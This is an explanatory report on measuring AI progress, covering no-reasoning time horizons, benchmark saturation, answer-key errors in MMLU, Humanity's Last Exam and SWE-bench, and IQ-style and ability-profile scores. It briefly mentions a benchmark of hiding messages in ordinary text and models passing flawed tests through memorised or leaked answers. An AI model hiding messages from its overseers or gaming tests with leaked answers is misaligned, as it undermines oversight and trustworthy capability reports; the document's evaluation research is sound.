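AI's own discoveries would create another data problem. Models understand today's AI methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and examples of them. When AI invents a new method, no such material will exist, and current models need many examples to learn something well. AI could write the material itself, but that would take time and computing power. Forethought would be surprised if all these data problems together more than doubled the period of rapid progress it expects.

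### How much models can do without written reasoning

If reasoning models have been making up for a slowdown in pretraining, the slowdown should be easier to see when they can't reason in writing. Greenblatt tested this in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* by having models answer easy math problems immediately, without a written chain of thought (CoT). Greenblatt then estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time.

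Redwood Research extended his work in June 2026 to 43 benchmarks and 14 models, from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.5. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge, the use of software tools, and skills that matter for safety, such as hiding a message in ordinary text. The researchers used prompts and restricted the answer format to stop the models from writing out steps before answering.

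To find the horizon, they needed to know how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had real timings for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to estimate the times. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rose. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

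GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled every 373 days. The researchers also measured difficulty by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that o3-mini needed to reason to the answer, instead of by human times. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve problems that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. On this measure, horizons had doubled every 437 days.

Without written reasoning, the horizon was doubling every 373 days, which would make it about 8 times as long over three years. On software tasks with reasoning allowed, it was doubling every 182 days, which would make it about 65 times as long. Growth without written reasoning was much slower but still exponential, so it doesn't support the idea that the underlying ability has stopped growing.

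However, the difference between the two rates is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 373-day figure runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182. The interval for the token measure, 341 to 571 days, excludes 182, but the researchers did not allow for uncertainty in o3-mini's token counts. When the online forum LessWrong featured the original post, *Estimating no-CoT task-completion time horizons*, the notice's writer was interested in seeing METR run the same test on its own tasks. Using the same tasks for both measurements would show how much of the difference comes from reasoning alone.

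The measured horizons may also be too low, because reasoning models don't usually answer immediately and might do better with other prompts. If this affects newer models more than older ones, true growth has been faster than measured growth.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of the test

Redwood Research had projected that the horizon without written reasoning would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. In September 2026, some of the same researchers gave most of the tasks to GPT-6 Astra and estimated in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had reached a similar figure, 30 minutes, using only mathematics. If these estimates are right, the horizon doubled two to four times in about five months, after years of doubling about once a year.

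The exact figure is very uncertain, because Astra did too well on the test. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The answer then depended on what the researchers did about the missing tasks:

| Treatment of the results | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the 31 short-answer benchmarks as they are | 2.5 hours |
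| Add 10 imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks, and assume Astra scores zero on them | 19 minutes |
| Leave out the benchmarks that Astra has nearly mastered | 9 minutes |
| Estimate a horizon for each benchmark that still allows it, and take the middle one | A few minutes |

The last two methods leave out the tasks on which Astra did best, so they probably underestimate it. The imaginary benchmarks correct for overestimation, but they assume that Astra would score zero on them. When one reader asked for evidence of this, the researchers replied that Astra already did badly at some short puzzles, so it would surely fail at long ones, but they agreed that the assumption was a big limitation. Even GPT-5.5's three-minute estimate had a confidence interval from under one minute to just over an hour, which covers all the likely values for Astra.

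The raw scores are better evidence that Astra improved. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Its score rose from 39% to 77% on Greenblatt's mathematics problems, and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual pattern puzzles. At sudoku it gained only 6 points. Part of the improvement may come from a new prompt, which the researchers found better at getting Astra to answer without reasoning.

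In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani tested models on questions that require linking several facts. He wrote many of them himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. To answer one of them, a model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time.

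Subramani then made the question longer by replacing "Belgrade" with a description of the city as the last national capital down the Danube, and Astra's score fell to 70%. When he also replaced "the Danube" with a description that began from Einstein's birthplace, the score fell to 20%. He thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. The horizon of 15 to 40 minutes therefore averages over very different tasks, and Astra fails at some that take a person much less time.

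It is also unclear whether Astra really answers without extra thinking, because its looped design sends information through the same parts of the network more than once before it produces any text. Subramani suspects that the loops give it more chances to recall and combine facts. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model and not to the loops, but he finds that explanation insufficient.

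When the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each mathematics problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 points. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they let the model do more computation before answering. A test that forbids written reasoning therefore does not fully separate a model's ability from the amount of computation it can do.

### The AI100 report

In November 2026, an expert panel repeated the claim that scaling was reaching its limits. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) had appointed the panel, as it does every five years, to assess the field. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reported that the panel thought scaling had driven the main advances since 2021 but was now "running into data and compute constraints". According to Constantin (2026), in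 *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The panel called the pace of AI progress over the past five years unprecedented, and said that the next five would be just as surprising if that pace continued. It did not say that progress had slowed, and it warned that its report would be out of date before anyone read it.

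The year's results support the panel's view of the pace of progress. Astra's performance without written reasoning had already passed the level researchers expected for 2028. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release.

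These results do not contradict the panel on scaling, because companies can get less from additional text and still improve their models in other ways. A shortage of computing power would be harder to get around, because larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the experiments that lead to better algorithms all require computation.

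## Exams with a maximum score, from ImageNet to Humanity's Last Exam

GPT-6 Astra scored so high on some benchmarks that they could hardly measure how much it had improved. This eventually happens with every exam that has a maximum score if models keep improving. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Scores flatten well before that point, even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

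### ImageNet

ImageNet was the standard test of image recognition in the 2010s. A program named five categories out of 1,000 for each photograph and was marked correct if the photograph belonged to any of them. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the best entry in the first annual contest, in 2010, got 28.2% of the photographs wrong. AlexNet, a neural network, cut the error rate to 15.3% in 2012, and a much deeper network reached 4.5% in 2015.

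| | 2010 to 2012 | 2012 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.8% to 84.7% | 84.7% to 95.5% |
| Points gained per year | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Fall in the error rate per year | 26% | 34% |

Accuracy rose only about half as fast in the second period, but the error rate fell faster. In 2017, an analyst concluded from the accuracy figures that progress in image recognition was slowing as programs reached human level, but later withdrew the claim because gains in accuracy have to shrink near 100%. The logarithm of the error rate is a fairer measure, since it falls by the same amount every time programs halve their errors. It fell in a roughly straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a sudden drop in 2012, when deep learning arrived.

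AI Impacts also estimated how long programs took to cross the human range. Five people who took the test without training scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The better of two annotators who had studied the categories scored 94.9%. Programs reached the untrained level in 2012, about 14 years after an early image classifier of 1998, and passed the better annotator in 2015.

Three years is far less than the 49 that chess programs needed, but the top of the ImageNet range is uncertain. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into 1,000 categories the way chess professionals practise chess from childhood. A more talented or better-trained person might have beaten the 2015 program, in which case the crossing would have taken longer.

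AI Impacts noted that accuracy kept climbing after 2015, but more slowly than before, with less than 5 points left to gain.

### What a point is worth near the top

A rise from 90% to 95% is half as many points as a rise from 50% to 60%, but it is nearly twice as large in log-odds (0.75 against 0.41). Measured by the logarithm of the error rate, it is about three times as large, because it halves the errors, while the rise from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth of them. Both scales imply that raw scores understate progress near the maximum, but by different amounts. Neither scale has been shown to have equal units, so a straight line on one of them is weak evidence that ability grew steadily.

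Small gains near the top are also hard to tell from luck. Suppose one model scores 96% on a test of 500 questions and another scores 97%. The standard error of the difference, which indicates how much it would vary with a different set of similar questions, is

√(0.96 × 0.04/500 + 0.97 × 0.03/500) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

Statisticians usually trust a difference only if it is at least about twice its standard error, and this one is smaller than its standard error. Establishing a one-point gap would take about 2,600 questions.

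The two models answer the same questions, which can make the comparison more precise, but not precise enough here. The first model missed 20 questions and the second missed 15. The difference would be clearest if the second missed only questions that the first also missed. The models would then differ on just five questions, all of which the second answered correctly. Five tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in 16, so even this result could be luck.

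Plotting the scores as log-odds corrects the false slowdown, but the last few points on the chart are the least reliable. On a 500-question test, the standard error of a single score is 0.09 log-odds at 50% and 0.26 at 97%, so the test measures ability about a third as precisely near the top as in the middle.

The precision falls because most of the questions have become too easy to distinguish between the models. In the Rasch model, a question that a model has a 99% chance of answering correctly gives about one twenty-fifth as much information about its ability as one it has an even chance of answering correctly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that the remaining information is therefore in the hardest questions, and that replacing these gets steadily more expensive as models improve. Few people can write a question at the limit of expert knowledge, and even fewer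 can check the answer.

### Wrong answers in the key

A question has an answer-key error if its official answer is wrong or disputable. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers, either by luck or because it has learned them.

Wrong keys also spoil the logarithm of the error rate as a measure of progress. Suppose a model's true error rate halves every year, which would give a straight line on a perfect test. With 5% of the keys wrong, and a model that never agrees with a wrong key, the line bends:

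| Year | True error rate | Measured error rate | Fall in measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | |
| 2 | 10% | 14.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 5% | 9.8% | 33% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 7.4% | 24% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 6.2% | 16% |

The model improves as fast in the fifth year as in the second, but the measured improvement is less than half as large. Researchers therefore have to check the questions to find out whether a slowdown is real.

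In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that almost every developer used to report. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. They asked whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether it matched the official answer. Where they could, they traced the question to its original source.

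Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. In virology the rate was 57%, and about a third of the official answers were wrong, probably because of mistakes in copying the questions from a textbook. In one logic question, two of the options were equivalent formulas, but only one counted as correct.

These errors changed the rankings. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the virology questions and ranked 16th. On the sound questions alone, it scored 93% and tied for first. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues took this as a possible sign that the models had memorised the official answers during pretraining.

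We can now learn little from MMLU about the best models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists it with ImageNet among the tests on which models match or exceed the human baseline. The best scores are above 90%, so faulty questions may account for most of the points these models still miss.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to replace tests like MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how they did it. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote questions, with prizes of up to $5,000 per question. The organisers first tested every question on several leading models and rejected any the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models and went on to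 human reviewers. The final public exam has 2,500 questions.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, o1 8.0% and GPT-5 25.3%. Part of this rise comes from how the questions were screened. The organisers chose questions that models of GPT-4o's generation had failed, which pushed those models' scores close to zero, and later models did not have that handicap. The exam's designers warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A new exam of this kind can therefore exaggerate growth at first, then hide it later as scores approach the maximum.

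Screening out the questions a model answers correctly also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key, and the screening model gets 90% of the sound questions right. It fails 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so about a third of the questions that survive are faulty. If the model gets 98% of the sound questions right, it fails only 19 of them, and nearly three-quarters of the survivors are faulty. Unless reviewers catch the errors, this share rises as models improve.

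*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) confirms the effect on ImageNet, where researchers have relabelled the images and can count the wrong labels. On images kept because models had misclassified them, 36 other models were right only 22% of the time. Of their errors, 48% were on images with a wrong label.

HLE's human reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI for scientific research, later checked the chemistry and biology questions with human experts and its own AI tools. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but people have made only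 a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element is probably not a gas.

When the exam's organisers did their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for deciding when an answer is wrong.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several leading models tried to solve it eight times, and an internal team made the final decision. Two independent teams proposed corrections for questions that were faulty but repairable. Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689.

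This does not mean that three-quarters of the exam is wrong. Some of the revisions corrected only the formatting or the worked solution, which do not affect a model's score. But the corrections that did matter had a large effect:

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Original score on revised questions | Corrected score on revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
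| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

The order of the three models stayed the same, but the gap between first and third shrank from 7 points to 5. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because the checkers used models' answers as evidence that an official answer was wrong. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested, but competitors' models gained about as much.

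At the time of that February 2026 audit, the best model scored below 50% even on the corrected exam, so HLE was not yet saturated. Stanford HAI reports that the leading models had gained 30 points on it within a year.

### Coding tests that reject correct code

Coding benchmarks can also have answer-key errors, where a test rejects correct code. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones.

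Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown. The company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description did not, such as a particular name for a function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

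That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best model was already within 3 points of it. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the rest may contain more faults. The slow rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is therefore poor evidence that improvement in coding ability had slowed.

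A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark, and for some problems, all three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a detail that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning included that detail from the project's later release notes.

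Leaked questions make progress look faster than it is, because newer models have had more chance to see the answers, which raises their scores. A maximum score has the opposite effect. On a benchmark with both problems, the two errors may partly cancel, but nobody can tell from the score by how much.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and counted 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

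The best score, 80.3%, is higher than the 70% a model could get from the sound tasks alone, so the top model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete work, and models may have guessed or remembered what other tests required. Faults in the scoring could therefore have raised scores on this benchmark as well as lowered them.

Audit figures are easy to misread because some describe a whole test and others only selected questions. The 6.49% for MMLU is an estimate for the whole test, while the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified applies only to problems that a model often failed. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates as high as 42%, for the school mathematics test GSM8K. But its chart covers only the 50 questions that a statistical method flagged as most suspicious, so the rate for the whole test is probably much lower.

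### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions. They did not define saturation as reaching human level, because a test can still separate two models that both outperform people. Their measure compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

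S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

S is 1 if the top five models are tied, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as highly saturated if S was at least 0.7, meaning the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met this standard.

The number depends on a debatable choice. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions, so a test of 2,500 questions counts as 50. If the top model scores 90% on that test and the fifth-ranked model scores 88%, S is about 0.9, which is very high saturation. The ordinary calculation gives a standard error of 0.9 points, so the 2-point gap would count as a real difference.

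When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, more than four-fifths of the benchmarks changed category on their five-category saturation scale, but the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. Their comparisons between kinds of benchmark are therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

The measure also ignores how high the scores are. A benchmark would look saturated if five companies' models all scored 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and acknowledge that they often could not distinguish it from true saturation.

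A benchmark's age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this difference alone could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, which may be because more questions make small differences visible. Multiple-choice tests saturated about as much as tests with open answers.

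Expert-written tests seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. But this advantage is uncertain because the groups differed considerably in age, and the newest tests have had less time to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues also found no difference when answers were kept secret, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had secret answers, too few to rule out a useful effect. Even when secrecy prevents leaks, models can still get better at answering the questions.

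Forty of the benchmarks had documented faults, including leaks, unclear questions and wrong answers. These were saturated more often than the other 20, but they were also 21 months older on average. People have had more time to find faults in older tests, so it is unclear whether the faults helped cause the saturation.

### Looking at how models reach correct answers

The usual response to saturation is to write a harder exam. Researchers can also combine many tests into one scale, as Epoch AI does, or set problems whose answers nobody knows, which avoids errors in the answer key. In October 2026, researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions published another approach in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*. Two students can both get full marks while one works more skilfully, so the researchers looked for signs of ability in the full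 transcripts of how models solved questions they got right.

They tested the idea on past models, whose results on harder questions they already knew. They collected benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and grouped models by half-year of release. They counted a question as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. The prediction methods used only the new models' correct transcripts on these easy questions. The researchers then used item response theory to estimate each new model's ability from the harder questions, and compared this estimate with the prediction.

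In the most successful method, an AI judge compared two transcripts at a time. The researchers then converted its judgements into an ability estimate, using the earlier models as reference points. Other methods scored each transcript separately or used features such as its length and style.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Scores alone | 1.37 |
| Scoring each transcript separately | 1.01 |
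| Length, style and similar features | 0.86 |
| Comparing transcripts in pairs | 0.26 |

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, comparing pairs cut the squared error by a factor of about five, so the typical error fell from about 1.2 units on the ability scale to about 0.5. The method worked just as well for models much better than any of the reference models, which is needed to track growth beyond the top of a test.

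However, this comparison makes the method look better than it should. Every new model had a perfect score on the easy questions, so the "scores alone" prediction gave each one the average ability of the previous half-year's models. Assuming that models would keep improving at their recent rate would probably have produced better predictions, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

The improvement was clear in coding and cybersecurity but not statistically significant in science and mathematics. In tests on earlier periods, the method failed to beat the simple average in 4 cases out of 10. It also depends on transcripts that companies may not release. When the researchers hid the models' written reasoning, the error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even then, the method beat the simple average in coding for all six commercial models they tried, including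 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The method's worst failure came in early 2025, with the first large group of reasoning models. The judges, which had only older kinds of model for reference, placed five reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 units below their true ability in mathematics. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the squared error, but the error was still far larger than for ordinary models. Anyone using the method at the time would have missed most of the reasoning models' sudden improvement in mathematics.

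## IQ scores, ability profiles and questions that people find easy

A mark of 90% on an exam doesn't show how a model compares with people unless people have taken the exam too. Some researchers therefore place models on a scale made from human results, or give them questions that almost anyone can answer. Because these measures include a human level for comparison, they should make it easier to see whether progress slows near that level.

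### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score is a rank among people, converted to a different set of numbers. The designers of an IQ test give it to a sample of the population and find out what share of the sample each result beats. They then convert that share to a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. Jaš, in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, gives the formula as

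IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the share of people who score lower, and Φ⁻¹(p) converts that share into the number of standard deviations above the average on a bell curve. For example, someone who scores higher than 84% of people is one standard deviation above average and has an IQ of 115.

| IQ | People who score higher |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 1 in 740 |
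| 160 | 1 in 32,000 |

The formula turns any ranking into a bell curve, so 15 points may not represent the same amount of ability at every point on the scale. If an economist converted incomes this way, the step from 130 to 145 would represent far more money than the step from 100 to 115. A model that starts at 100 and gains 15 points a year overtakes 34% of people in the first year, another 14% in the second and another 2% in the third. These figures don't show whether its ability is growing steadily.

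The IQ scale also has an upper limit. Ranking first among about 8 billion people would mean an IQ of about 195, and real tests reach their limit much sooner. If the designers of a test set its scale using 2,000 people, the best of them would be at about 149, and any higher score would be a guess about people the designers never tested. Two models that beat everyone in the sample have the same rank, even if one is far better than the other.

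### IQ scores for models

The website TrackingAI gives language models a public online test from Mensa Norway and a private, offline set of IQ-style questions, which models are less likely to have seen in training. According to Jaš, the best score on the Mensa test rose from about 80 in May 2024 to about 140 in September 2025, and the best score on the private test rose from about 70 to 125. One person in 260 scores above 140, and one in 21 scores above 125.

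Jaš suspects that some models were trained on the public questions. Older models did fairly well on the public test, while most of the top scores on the private test came from very recent models. But scores on the two tests grew by nearly the same amount, 60 points and 55 points in 16 months. If the public questions did leak, the leak seems to have raised scores without much affecting their growth rate.

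Jaš extended the trend and projected a Mensa score of 170 by September 2026. However, Jaš also gives the test's range as 85 to 145, and VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that two models had tied at 145. If the test can't give a higher score, the trend had to flatten at 145 no matter how much the models improved.

The AI IQ site, created by the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, estimates a model's IQ from its scores on 12 benchmarks rather than from an IQ test. The benchmarks are grouped into abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. Shea drew a curve by hand for each benchmark to convert its scores into IQs, and a model's overall IQ is the average of its four group scores. The maximum IQ is lower on benchmarks that are easy or whose answers may have leaked. As VentureBeat reported, the site put GPT-4 Turbo near 75 in October 2023 and GPT-5.5 near 136 in May 2026,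 a gain of about two points a month.

These IQs and their rate of growth depend on Shea's judgement of how hard each benchmark is. Suppose his curve converted a benchmark score of 20% to an IQ of 100 and a score of 60% to an IQ of 130. A model that rose from 20% to 60% would gain 30 IQ points. If the curve instead converted 60% to an IQ of 115, the same model would gain 15. The site shows the shapes of its curves but not the data behind them. The site also relies on SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam, which contain many faulty questions.

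### Why a test for people may measure something else in a model

A short set of puzzles is more informative about a person than about a model, because a person's skill at one mental task often predicts their skill at others, and this is less true of models. Repeating a long list of digits backwards tests a person's memory but is trivial for a computer program. A vocabulary test shows how much a person has picked up from limited reading, but a language model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A model that misreads a picture puzzle can look worse at reasoning than it is.

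An IQ of 136 would place GPT-5.5 higher than 119 out of 120 people. Yet ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that ordinary people can learn by playing.

An average hides such gaps. A model that scored 160, 160, 112 and 112 in AI IQ's four groups would get an overall IQ of 136, the same as a model that scored 136 in all four. The first profile would be very unusual in a person.

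### ADeLe, which rates the questions

ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) avoids ranks by rating how much each question demands. It uses 18 dimensions drawn from research on mental abilities, including attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of various subjects, and describes what each level from 0 to 5 requires. In spatial reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, picturing where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. In most of the knowledge dimensions, levels 1 to 5 run from elementary school to graduate study.

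They then had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 dimensions, and checked some of the ratings against human judgement. To measure a model's ability on one dimension, they used only the questions that demanded at least as much on that dimension as on any other. They fitted a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures on these questions, and defined its ability as the level of demand at which it would get half the questions right. A score of 4 for knowledge of natural science means the model answers about half of the undergraduate-level questions correctly.

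Other researchers used the scores of 21 models to study growth over time, and placed school pupils on the same dimensions. They took 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for 13-to-14-year-olds, and looked up what share of pupils had answered each one correctly. They imagined a pupil who answers every question that at least 20% of real pupils got right and fails all the others. They gave this pupil, who would be at about the top fifth of the age group, an ability profile by the same method as the models.

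The best models overtook the pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of dimensions, out of ten, where the two could be compared. The comparison is approximate because it assumes that the pupil gets every easier question right and every harder one wrong, which no real pupil does.

On almost every group of dimensions, the best models' scores rose in a straight line. The lines did not bend at the pupil's level, which is evidence that growth did not slow there, although a good 14-year-old is far below the best person alive. ADeLe also doesn't show the speed-up since 2024 that appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers fitted only straight lines, which can't reveal a change of pace. They judged by eye, and by how closely the lines fit the scores, that straight lines were enough. The fit was poor for attention and scanning, the ability to find relevant details in a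 text.

A straight line on most of these dimensions means that models went from school-level to undergraduate-level questions about as fast as they went from undergraduate to graduate level. Whether those steps are equal gains in ability depends on how ability is defined. The Volume dimension has a more natural unit, because tasks at each level take a competent person about ten times as long as tasks at the level below. A straight line there means that the length of the tasks that models can manage has grown exponentially.

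It is hard to score the newest models with ADeLe because none of its questions is above level 5, and the best models score above 5 on every dimension. The researchers have to estimate those scores from how reliably models answer questions that are too easy for them. Suppose a model gets 90% of level-5 questions right, which is odds of 9 to 1, or 2.2 in log-odds. If its log-odds fall by one for each extra level of difficulty, they reach zero (a 50% success rate) at level 7.2, which is its score. If they fall by two per level, its score is 6.1. The researchers estimate how steeply the log-odds fall from easier questions, and nobody can check whether the rate stays the same above level 5.

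The method can also misjudge models with uneven abilities. For example, a question might require level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. A model that is brilliant at mathematics but knows little biology may fail it, and ADeLe would count the failure against the model's mathematical ability. The 21 models did not include any of Anthropic's Claude models. All the questions were in text, so ADeLe does not measure how well models interpret images.

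### Humanity's First Exam

Models did worst at visual perception on a test that Google researchers published in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy to understand and that at least one model had answered incorrectly. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four. Those in a group need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

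On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also asked each model every question six times. They used the results to calculate how often the model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

One slip can be expensive. If a model gets a question right on five of six tries, four tries picked at random are all correct only a third of the time, so the whole group scores a third at best. The best possible score is still 100%, but small differences on a single try become large ones:

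| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models scored much higher than the figures in the last column because they tend to miss the same questions every time. On average, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

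People would lose points on this measure too. Before the exam was final, four people tried one question from each group, and Kelly and colleagues kept the group only if at least three of them were right. Even in the groups they kept, a single person's answer was correct 90.8% of the time, lower than the best models' scores on a single try. People miscopied letters and made arithmetic mistakes, and they had no calculators. If their errors were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a person who has solved a question once will usually solve it again, but nobody measured it. The 86% therefore doesn't prove that the best models are less reliable than people.

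The exam is better evidence that different things are hard for models and for people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, while 58% of the questions included a picture. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. On the first versions of the questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbol handling, and models did the reverse. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between people's and models' accuracy was −0.64, so the kinds that were easier for people tended to be harder for models.

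More reasoning helped models much less with pictures than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for 16 correct answers rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbol handling, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. A model that misreads a picture can reason carefully and still get the wrong answer.

Newer models did better than older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 83% with 16 correct answers, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, scored 92%. However, the exam includes only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 or soon after got wrong, so it can exaggerate growth at first, as Humanity's Last Exam did.

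### ARC-AGI-3 and learning without instructions

Models do better on exams and IQ tests when they have seen similar questions before. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, tried to prevent this with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. The games need no language and no knowledge of the world beyond basic ideas such as objects and space.

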